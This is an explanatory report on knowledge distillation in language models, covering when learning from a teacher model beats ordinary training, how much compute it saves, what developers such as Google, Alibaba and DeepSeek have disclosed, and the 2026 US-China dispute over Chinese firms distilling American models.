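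In on-policy distillation, a teacher's test scores can be a poor guide to how much a student will learn from it. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been improved by reinforcement learning and trained it with a related 7-billion-parameter model, which had slightly higher scores, as the teacher. The student fell back to roughly its level before reinforcement learning. Using the student's own earlier version as the teacher had almost exactly the same effect. The larger model had learned from the same material as that earlier version, so it had nothing new to teach, and the distillation overwrote what the student had since learned. After further reinforcement learning, the same kind of 7-billion-parameter model became a much better teacher.

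Teacher and student also need to reason in similar ways. Li's team measures this by how often the two models' most probable next tokens match. In successful runs the overlap rose from 72 to 91 percent, while in failed ones it barely changed. Training the student on some of the teacher's text first can make a failing run succeed.

### How a student can surpass its teacher

A student can do better than its teacher when it learns from several teachers or also learns from another source. Hinton's team averaged the predictions of ten speech-recognition networks, which raised accuracy from 58.9 percent for a single network to 61.1 percent. A single student trained on those averaged predictions reached 60.8 percent, which was better than a typical network in the group but slightly worse than the ten combined.

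Filtering has a similar effect. If a teacher solves a problem in three of ten attempts, the student can be trained on only the three correct solutions. Developers can also combine the teacher's scores with a reward for correct answers, as Xiaomi did for MiMo-V2-Flash. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), this keeps a later MiMo model from being limited by the ability of any one teacher.

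Even with one teacher and no reward, a student sometimes outperforms its teacher. Some of the students Busbridge's team trained reached a lower loss than their teachers, and *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) cites earlier cases in which a student of the same capacity did better. A plausible explanation is that some of a teacher's errors are random, so a student that learns from many examples can learn the pattern without copying all the errors.

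*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tries to make a student surpass its teacher by exaggerating the difference between a specialist and the base model it came from. If the specialist made a token twice as probable as the base model did, an exaggeration factor of 1.25 raises the target to about 2.4 times the base model's probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. With this factor, students beat their teachers in mathematics and coding in every setting tested. At 1.5, training could become unstable and results could get worse, possibly because the student had begun to exploit flaws in the exaggerated scores.

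## When distillation costs less than ordinary training

Whether distillation saves compute depends on how long the student trains and whether the total includes the teacher's compute. The best evidence comes from Busbridge and colleagues, who pretrained models on up to 512 billion tokens. They trained students only on the teacher's full probabilities and compared them with ordinarily trained models of the same size.

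### How the teacher's loss affects the student

The team fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs. The formula gives the student's loss as the teacher's loss plus a gap, which reflects how imperfectly the student imitates the teacher. The gap shrinks if the student has more parameters or sees more text. It widens as the teacher improves, and widens faster the further the teacher is ahead of what the student could reach by ordinary training.

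For a student with 2 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the published coefficients give these values:

| Teacher's loss | Gap | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.07 | 0.03 | 2.10 |
| 1.90 | 0.16 | 2.06 |
| 1.70 | 0.38 | 2.08 |

Ordinary training on the same text would give the student a loss of 2.07. The first teacher's loss is no lower than that, so learning from it makes the student worse than ordinary training would. Learning from the second teacher helps. The third teacher is better than the second, but the gap between teacher and student widens by more than the teacher improves, so the student does worse than it did with the second (the capacity gap). The formula's predictions are typically off by up to 1 percent, or about 0.02, so differences this small indicate which result is better but not by exactly how much.

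The teacher's size doesn't appear in the formula. The team tested this by training teachers of many sizes with equal compute, so the large ones saw little text and the small ones saw a lot. Plotted against the teacher's loss, the students' losses followed one smooth curve whatever the teacher's size. A large teacher with little training and a smaller one with much more training therefore work equally well if their losses are equal, but the smaller one takes less compute to run.

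### Who pays for the teacher

Distilling one student can involve three costs: training the student, running the teacher to get its predictions, and training the teacher. With the usual rule of thumb, they add up to:

total compute = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from, and D_T is the number the teacher was trained on. The middle term has a factor of 2 because predictions need only a forward pass.

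Suppose a developer wants the 2-billion-parameter student above and uses a teacher with 20 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens:

- Training the student takes 6 × 2 billion × 500 billion = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.
- The teacher's predictions take 2 × 20 billion × 500 billion = 2 × 10²² FLOP.
- Training the teacher takes 6 × 20 billion × 400 billion = 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.

The total is 7.4 × 10²² FLOP, about 12 times the compute needed to train the student alone. Busbridge and colleagues distinguish four cases, depending on which parts of the teacher's compute the developer has to count. The last column shows the loss their formula for ordinary training predicts for a 2-billion-parameter model if the developer used the whole total to train it on more text. The distilled student's loss is 2.06 in every case.

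| Costs counted | When this applies | Total (FLOP) | Loss from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | The teacher and its stored predictions already exist | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 2.07 |
| Student and predictions | The teacher exists but has to be run | 2.6 × 10²² | 2.03 |
| Student and teacher training | The teacher is new, but many students share its stored predictions | 5.4 × 10²² | 2.02 |
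| All three | The teacher is new and has one student | 7.4 × 10²² | 2.01 |

Ordinary training does clearly better in the last row. The same holds across the student sizes and budgets the team examined, except that the two methods' results converge when compute is very large. The team argues that this is expected, because otherwise distillation would minimise the loss better than training on it directly. This is plausible but not proven, because a different training signal can sometimes speed up learning.

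Sharing the teacher greatly reduces the compute per student. If ten such students reuse the stored predictions, each accounts for a tenth of the teacher's 6.8 × 10²² FLOP, and the total per student falls to 1.28 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.1 times the compute used for its own training. Ordinary training with that much compute would still give a slightly lower loss, 2.05. By the same formulas, a few dozen students would have to share this teacher for distillation to match the loss of ordinary training at equal compute. A teacher trained with less compute lowers that number. One with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens would need roughly one to two dozen students, each trained on 40 billion tokens.

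Distillation would do better in the second row with a smaller teacher. Running a teacher takes N_T/(3 × N_S) times as much compute as training the student on the same tokens, which is 3.3 times as much for a teacher ten times the student's size. Suppose the developer already has a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens, and wants to train the student on only 40 billion. Running this teacher adds two thirds to the compute needed to train the student. The student reaches a loss of about 2.16, compared with 2.19 for ordinary training with the same total compute.

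The best kind of teacher therefore depends on which uses of compute count. If the teacher already exists and only the compute for its predictions counts, it should be small and heavily trained. If it has to be trained but its predictions will be stored and shared, Hoffmann's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter reaches a given loss with the least compute. If training the teacher, generating its predictions and training the student all count, the best teacher for a long training run is only slightly larger than the student.

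### Storing predictions for reuse

Stored predictions take up a lot of space. In the experiments of Busbridge and colleagues, the teacher gave a probability for each of 32,168 possible tokens at every position. That takes about 129 kilobytes per position, or about 64 petabytes for the 500 billion tokens in the example. Keeping only the 128 most probable tokens reduces this more than 100-fold, but it raised the student's loss by 0.11, which is more than distillation usually lowers it. The team recovered nearly all of that loss by giving the correct next token 30 percent of the weight in training. *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar method for GLM-4-9B, which has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. Keeping at most 100 of them per position cut storage 4,000-fold, to about 15 terabytes.

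Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, is an example of several students sharing one teacher. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that the developers ran their existing 8-billion-parameter model once over 1.7 trillion tokens and used its predictions to train students of 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Generating the predictions took about a third of the compute for the new family. That total excludes the teacher's original training on 15 trillion tokens, which would have made up about 90 percent of the compute if included. The developers say their students took 2 to 10 times less compute to train than comparable small models, but this figure also excludes the teacher's training, and the comparison models came from other developers, who used different data.

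### Training the small model for longer

A developer without a teacher can train the small model on far more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) cites the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens (about 290 per parameter), and Google's Gemma, trained on 6 trillion (about 860 per parameter). Some small models are now trained on around 2,000 tokens per parameter.

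The formulas of Busbridge and colleagues allow a comparison for the 2-billion-parameter student. In this table the 20-billion-parameter teacher and its predictions are free:

| Training tokens | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 2.23 | 2.15 |
| 150 billion | 2.13 | 2.10 |
| 500 billion | 2.07 | 2.06 |
| 4 trillion | 2.02 | 2.02 |

A student distilled on 40 billion tokens reaches a loss that ordinary training would need about 108 billion tokens to match. By 4 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter, this advantage has disappeared. Distillation changes how fast the student learns but not what a network of its size can represent, so both methods approach the same minimum loss, about 1.98 for this student. With a badly chosen teacher, long distillation gives worse results than ordinary training.

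Larger students benefit from distillation up to larger compute budgets because they take longer to approach the lowest loss they can reach. Distillation therefore tends to suit a developer with a larger model and a modest budget, while ordinary training tends to suit one with a small model and a lot of compute. The team suggests starting with distillation and switching to ordinary training later, but didn't test this.

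Long training has become more attractive as developers use more compute to answer questions. A smaller model can make more attempts at a problem with the same compute, which helps when the user needs only one attempt to succeed. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* argues that a developer who plans training and repeated attempts as one compute budget should therefore train a smaller model for longer. This reasoning applies however the small model is made, so it also strengthens the case for distillation where a suitable teacher already exists.

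Long training does need a lot of text. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found that students needed roughly a third as much data as ordinary models for the same performance, close to the 2.7-fold saving in the table's first row. But saving data didn't always save compute. They trained a small language model on books with three different teachers, and with two of them, distillation took more compute than ordinary training, counting the teacher's predictions.

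When no more text is available, ordinary training can't catch up with distillation by using more of it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this situation by limiting the training text to 200 million tokens but not limiting compute. Their best single model with 300 million parameters, trained on the same text many times, reached a loss of 3.57. Averaging the predictions of eight such models lowered the loss to 3.32. They then trained one student of the same size on a mixture of the original text and new text generated by the eight models. Its loss was 3.36, so it kept 83 percent of the gain.

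Kim and colleagues estimate that even an infinitely large single model trained on the 200 million tokens would only reach a loss of 3.43. A student can therefore beat ordinary training at any model size when text is limited and there is enough compute to train eight teachers. The experiment was very small, but they expect these conditions to become more common because they estimate that web text grows 3 percent a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold.

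### Does only the teacher's loss matter?

The claim that only a teacher's loss matters seems not to hold for text unlike the models' training data. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens, then used each to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. On held-out text from the same collection, teachers of every size showed nearly the same relationship between their loss and the student's performance when the student relied mainly on the teacher, as Busbridge's law predicts. On other kinds of text, the relationship varied with teacher size, and a smaller teacher with more training often helped more than a larger one with a lower loss.

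A teacher the same size as the student, trained on 300 billion tokens, gave the best results on downstream tests such as exam questions. It raised accuracy by 4.3 percent relative to ordinary training, while the 8-billion-parameter teacher, trained for equally long, raised it by only 2.8 percent. Someone choosing among existing teachers should therefore test them on the tasks that matter rather than simply pick the one with the lowest loss.

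These results don't justify training a teacher for just one student, though. The winning teacher was the same size as the student and answered 43.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about 42 percent for the student, so a developer who had paid to train that teacher could use it instead.

Lu and Liu also found that a teacher weaker than the student can help. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the student's test accuracy by 1.3 percent. By the compute formula, training and running this teacher adds 38 percent to the student's compute. In the team's results, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher on 60 percent more text improved by about 4.5 percent, so more text was probably the better use of compute. The small gains from distillation may also be slightly overstated, because the team tried six weights for the teacher's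 predictions and reported the best result.

Better methods might make distillation more competitive with ordinary training. In ordinary distillation the teacher makes predictions only for real text, but its predictions for distorted text contain further information about what it has learned. Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, used such predictions in the early part of training. In the most successful version, they merged each pair of neighbouring tokens into one blurred input and trained the student to match the teacher's prediction for it, then used ordinary distillation for the rest of the run.

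For a student with 135 million parameters, plain distillation lowered the loss by only 0.017 compared with ordinary training, and blurring the inputs lowered it by another 0.025. With a 0.5-billion-parameter student and a different teacher, the blurred inputs lowered the loss by 0.020 and raised average test accuracy by about one percentage point. The benefit depends on the teacher, since training the small model on the same blurred inputs without one gave worse results than ordinary training.

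The method more than doubles the benefit of distillation for the smaller student, but that benefit was small. The teacher had 1.7 billion parameters, so running it took about four times as much compute as training the student. By Hoffmann's formula with the corrected constants, using that compute to train the student on more text instead would have lowered the loss by more than 0.2. The method is useful for developers who have already decided to distil, but it doesn't give others a reason to start.

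### Teachers improved by reinforcement learning

Ordinary training can catch up in these experiments because both methods train a model to predict ordinary text, and that text contains what the teacher learned. Reinforcement learning can give a teacher skills that a model might not learn at all from more web pages. We can't tell from the law of Busbridge and colleagues how distillation compares in that case, because their teachers learned only from C4, a collection of English web pages, and most of their models scored close to chance on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Busbridge and colleagues also can't be sure the law applies to students that learn from a teacher's written answers.

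The fair comparison for distillation from such a teacher is reinforcement learning on the student itself. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for mathematics in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*. They improved Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning, then used each one to teach an unimproved model of every size by on-policy distillation.

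When teacher and student were the same size, the student's best accuracy was within half a percentage point of what reinforcement learning achieved directly. A developer who needs only one model would therefore pay for both reinforcement learning and distillation, but get about the same accuracy as from reinforcement learning alone. Larger teachers didn't reliably help. The smallest student reached 40.8 percent with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but only 37.7 percent with the 14-billion-parameter one.

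The saving again comes from using a teacher more than once. A developer can run reinforcement learning on one small model and pass the skill on to a whole family of models. Every student larger than its teacher outperformed that teacher. However, the 14-billion-parameter student reached only 77.7 percent with the smallest teacher, compared with 87.3 percent with a teacher its own size. Every chain of progressively larger intermediate models produced a lower final score than distilling directly from the smallest teacher.

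The teacher's size matters here as well as its score. According to the fitted formula, if two teachers have equal scores and one is twice as large, the larger one's student makes about 20 percent more errors. This estimate is uncertain because larger teachers almost always had higher scores in the main experiments. The team could separate the effects of size and score only by adding five runs with weaker teachers.

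On-policy distillation saves compute mainly by needing fewer training steps than reinforcement learning, as in the experiment by Thinking Machines Lab. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) points out that both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass per update, so distillation doesn't save compute on each step. It compares the model with a teacher, which is usually somewhat larger than the frozen reference copy of the model used in reinforcement learning. Shorter answers can also reduce the time per step. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter student, a method combining distillation with reinforcement learning soon took less time per step than reinforcement learning alone, because the student had learned its teacher's concise style.

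Distillation takes more compute when the student model learns to reason at length. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares small models trained on a teacher's written reasoning with larger models trained on ordinary short answers. The reasoning texts are 5 to 20 times as long, so both training and using the model take more compute. With equal compute for training and use, the larger models trained on short answers were among the best choices or close to them in most comparisons. Reasoning distillation consistently helped on open-ended tasks, where the model has to produce the answer itself, but not on multiple-choice questions.

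## What large teachers have done for a developer's own smaller models

Many AI developers train one very large model, use it to teach several smaller ones, and offer those at a much lower price. The compute used to train the teacher then supports a family of products.

By a rough calculation, distilling DeepSeek's R1 into a 14-billion-parameter student saves compute overall once the student has written about 14 billion tokens, or 1.4 million long answers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens of R1's text are enough to distil it into another model. R1 activates 37 billion parameters for each token, so writing that text takes about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training the student on it once takes about as much again. The student then uses 46 billion fewer FLOP than R1 for every token it writes. If the developer also has to pretrain the student, on 12 trillion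 tokens, the student must write about 22 trillion tokens to make up for the compute, which would happen only in a heavily used product.

### What developers have disclosed

Google uses distillation during pretraining. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on its second family of small open models, describes training the smaller models in the family to match a large model's probabilities for each token. The report also mentions that Google had used distillation for Gemini 1.5. When Google announced the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2024, it named Gemini 1.5 Pro as the teacher.

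*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google sampled 256 of 262,000 possible tokens at each position, in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, and trained the student on those alone. The 27-billion-parameter model learned from 14 trillion tokens, and the 1-billion-parameter model from 2 trillion, or 2,000 tokens per parameter. According to the formulas of Busbridge and colleagues, distillation would barely lower the loss of such a small model after so much text. Google may have wanted gains on particular tasks that don't show up in the average loss. The teacher was probably a Gemini 2.0 model, because Gemma 3 uses the same token list, but this is a guess.

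In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters out of nearly 2 trillion. While Behemoth was still in training, Meta used it to teach Llama 4 Maverick, which has 17 billion active parameters. Epoch AI mentions later reports that Meta had discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model. A teacher can therefore be useful even if no customer ever runs it. However, Behemoth is weak evidence that using a large teacher is worthwhile, because Meta later estimated that its newer methods could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

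Alibaba has published one of the most detailed recipes, in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Only the two flagship models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, went through all four stages of post-training, which included two rounds of reinforcement learning. Alibaba instead trained six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, first on text generated by teachers and then by on-policy distillation. It used the same method for the small versions of its image-reading models, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

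Alibaba also found signs that distillation widened the range of problems a small model could solve. With 64 attempts at each problem, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 90.0 percent of AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning left this figure unchanged, while distillation raised it to 93.3 percent, a gain of one problem on the 30-problem test. On AIME 2025, distillation again added one problem and reinforcement learning added none.

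The 2026 reports from DeepSeek, Nvidia and Xiaomi mostly describe merging specialist models of the same size, which doesn't make a model cheaper to run. OpenAI generally doesn't disclose how it makes its cheaper models. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI distilled its "mini" models from larger ones and guesses from their speed that they have several times fewer parameters.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with GPT-5.5, the flagship that OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier. Luna costs a fifth as much per token. It beat GPT-5.5 on 7 of 10 tests of agentic and professional work, but lost on 14 of the 23 tests overall. Distillation from a larger model could explain how Luna came so close, but that is also a guess. Every setting of Terra, the middle model, was worse value than some setting of Luna or of Sol,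 the most capable one, so customers had little reason to buy Terra.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek's results show how much of a teacher's ability students of different sizes retain. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company collected 800,000 examples generated with R1 and trained open Qwen and Llama models on them, without reinforcement learning. The students started as other companies' base models, but DeepSeek owned the teacher and did the distillation. The table shows the Qwen students' scores in percent.

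| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The largest student activates almost as many parameters per token as R1, so it saves little compute. It mainly saves memory, since R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. The 14-billion-parameter student needs 38 percent of R1's compute per token and scores only slightly lower than the largest student.

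Below that size, the losses depend heavily on the test. The smallest student keeps 86 percent of R1's score on MATH-500, but its 33.8 percent on GPQA, a four-choice test, is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. It beat GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9 to 9.3 percent but lost to it on GPQA, where GPT-4o scored 49.9 percent. A single mathematics test can therefore make a small student look much more capable than it is.

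DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter base model. After more than 10,000 steps, the model scored 47.0 percent on AIME, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled version, and it also scored lower on the other three tests. Earlier attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts had not meaningfully improved AIME scores. These small models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

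The gap at 32 billion parameters may partly reflect how well DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning at that size. Two months later Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that it credited to large-scale reinforcement learning. It scores 79.5 percent on the same test, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report*. The French company Mistral found a much smaller advantage for distillation. *Scale or Reason?* cites an average of 60.7 for its 24-billion-parameter model after distillation from a larger one, and 58.9 after reinforcement learning alone. Small models can evidently learn to reason without a stronger teacher, but learning from one usually takes less compute.

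### How much compute distillation saves

Distillation saves much more compute on some skills than on others. Epoch AI estimates that matching the gains from distilling R1 into Qwen models would take several times more pretraining compute on GPQA, but orders of magnitude more on MATH.

For a broader set of skills, Epoch AI points to Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. It outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which means a sixth of the training compute for models of equal size. This sixfold saving is an upper bound on distillation's contribution, because better data or other training methods may explain some of it. It also excludes the teachers' compute. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can reduce training compute several-fold across a wide range of skills, but would be surprised if a student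 a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep all of them.

### What small students lose

The loss can be hard to notice in everyday use. Epoch AI reports that human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. But it adds, without giving figures, that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

The scores of Alibaba's models support this, but they also show that factual recall isn't the only weakness:

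| Test | 235 billion (flagship) | 14 billion | 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 93.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge in many subjects) | 92.7 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge in 44 languages) | 78.7 | 71.7 | 51.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 85.7 | 79.3 | 48.3 |

The smallest of these models scores 27 points below the flagship on regional knowledge but only 5 points below it on MATH-500. On AIME, whose problems are much harder, the gap is 37 points. The knowledge tests measure some reasoning and language skill as well as recall.

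A plausible reason for the weak recall is that a model has to store each fact in its parameters, whereas one general method can solve many similar calculations. A teacher can improve the student's methods but can't give it more room for facts. A search tool can supply some of the missing facts.

Luna has a different problem with recall. On MRCR, a long-conversation test, it scored 41.3 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for GPT-5.5. The details it has to recall are in the text it is reading, so this weakness can't come from a lack of stored facts.

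### Why a given capability gets cheaper

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast the price of a fixed test score falls. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a test by the token price at the time, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

ln(price) = constant + b × ln(s/(1 − s)) + c × t

Here s is the score, t is the date in years, and c gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score.

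On GPQA-Diamond, the price fell 5.3-fold a year. Shrinking profit margins could explain part of this fall, so the team repeated the analysis with only open models. Any company can host an open model, which should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The price of open models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware for a given level of performance also became 30 percent cheaper each year, and removing that effect leaves a 3.2-fold yearly fall (4.6 × 0.7 ≈ 3.2). The same steps give a 3.3-fold yearly fall for competition mathematics.

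The threefold figure is uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA. The team also dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. This reflects what a careful buyer would choose, but it excludes new models that show no progress. With all open models included, the hardware-adjusted factor is 0.85 for GPQA, which means the price rose slightly, and 1.9 for competition mathematics.

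In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes proposes that distillation is the main cause of the threefold fall. As the largest models improve, their students improve too, so small models reach scores that used to require large ones. R1's students fit this explanation. One with 7 billion parameters scored six times as high on AIME as GPT-4o. But Byrnes doesn't measure the effect of distillation, and other changes were also lowering running costs. For example, even before Alibaba's post-training distillation, the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B performs about as well as the older Qwen2.5-32B with less than a tenth of the active parameters. Its mixture-of-experts design and better data probably explain most of that, although stronger models may have written some of the data.

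Researchers also disagree about whether the threefold figure includes distillation. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues count it, along with better data and mixture of experts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead lists distillation among the reasons unadjusted prices fell faster, by 9 to 900 times a year depending on the test and score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues seem right, because restricting the data to open models and adjusting for hardware doesn't remove the effect of distillation.

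A developer could test Byrnes's proposal by training each small model in a family with and without a teacher, using the same text and architecture, and repeating this for each new generation. If distillation is the main cause of falling prices, the price of reaching a fixed score should fall by much less than threefold a year for the models trained without a teacher. Researchers outside the companies could compare price trends for open models that did and didn't learn from a stronger model, as far as their developers disclose this. The proposal also implies that prices should fall more slowly on tests of factual recall, where students lag behind.

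Distillation makes an existing capability cheaper to use, but someone has to train the largest model first. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. If developers stopped training stronger teachers, students could keep improving until they had learned what they could from the existing ones. After that, further price cuts would have to come from other sources.

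### Whether small models can help build the next teacher

A small model can write training text for a larger one. Alibaba used QwQ-32B to write the worked solutions that first trained its Qwen3 flagships in long reasoning. It kept this stage short so that the solutions would not limit what the flagships could learn later. At the start of reinforcement learning, the 235-billion-parameter model scored 70.1 percent on AIME 2024, below QwQ-32B's 79.5, but after 170 steps it scored 85.1. Bao and colleagues found that without reinforcement learning afterward, a much smaller teacher can hold the student back.

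Small models are less suitable for choosing practice problems for a larger one. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba had an early version of the flagship attempt each problem 16 times and discarded those it never solved. A small student would probably have failed many problems that were hard but still useful for the flagship.

Experiments on small models are faster, but their results can be misleading. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning failed on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and produced substantial gains only on models with 32 billion or more. If DeepSeek had relied on the smaller models, it might have given up on the method that produced R1. DeepSeek also concludes in its report that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

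Cheap models could also do some of the research themselves. If students can do a research task with a third of the compute, the same chips can run three times as many AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a limit on what this can achieve:

maximum research output = L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is what the human researchers produce without AI, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At the paper's baseline of σ = 0.61, an unlimited number of AI copies would raise output at most about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 35-fold if it can do three quarters. Distillation increases the number of copies, but raising α requires more capable models.

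These limits are rough because nobody has measured σ for AI research. The formula also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments and training. Students that run on fewer chips don't remove that need, but a company that uses them as AI researchers has more chips left for training the next teacher.

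## How far distillation lets other developers catch up

Developers that can't afford the largest training runs can still train on text generated by the leading developers' models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. The available estimates suggest that distillation makes up for a good part of a tenfold gap in compute, but not all of it.

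A developer that distills another company's model pays only for the model's answers, because the other company has already paid to train it. The developer usually doesn't get the model's output probabilities and often doesn't see its full reasoning.

### How much text the followers collect

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) counts the exchanges with Claude models that the company attributes to five Chinese developers. An exchange is one request and the model's reply.

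| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April |

That makes about 190 million exchanges in five months. In April, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate that an earlier Anthropic report had put the total for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax at 16 million. The periods in the table differ, so the totals don't reliably show who relied on Claude most. DeepSeek's total is only a twelfth of Alibaba's, but it averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day in its two weeks, roughly half of Alibaba's daily average.

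Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and helped to build the Olmo models, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, 190 million exchanges would contain 2 to 5 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's set of example answers has about 20 billion, so 1 percent of the collected text would be at least as much. Not all of it becomes training text, though. Lambert points out that developers often use a strong model to process and refine data they already have, which uses many tokens but produces few to train on.

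The amount looks smaller compared with the text that the leaders' models generate to train their successors. Zhu Wenjia, who works on post-training at ByteDance, cites industry guesses that the leading American companies pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, and thinks models may have generated at least half of that (speech reported by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏*, 2026). If he is right, the followers collect a few percent as much synthetic text as the leaders have. But they can choose what to ask for, and a few billion well-chosen tokens can transfer a lot of skill.

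### The dispute between the US and China

In September 2026, three US security agencies made the most sweeping accusation. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) of collecting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". According to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, they accept that distillation is legitimate in itself, but object that Chinese developers use it to keep closing the gap without investing as much in research.

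The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, 2026). If DeepSeek learned from American models, a full account would include part of their training cost, but DeepSeek itself would still have spent little.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times, November 2026) and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In an early example from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples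 to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can use the answer to one expensive query repeatedly in training.

At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All of these sources have a side in the dispute, and none offered a measurement of how much distillation contributed.

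The Chinese officials are right that the practice is common. According to LawAI, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open models. Anyone can download those models for free, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged that the campaigns against their models breached their terms of service, which Toner describes as a contractual violation. How a developer obtained the text doesn't affect how much a model can learn from it, so the legal dispute doesn't settle how far distillation lets other developers catch up.

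### Several-fold savings, but probably not tenfold

Epoch AI starts from the premise that a method helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than it helps the leaders. If both become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute is still tenfold.

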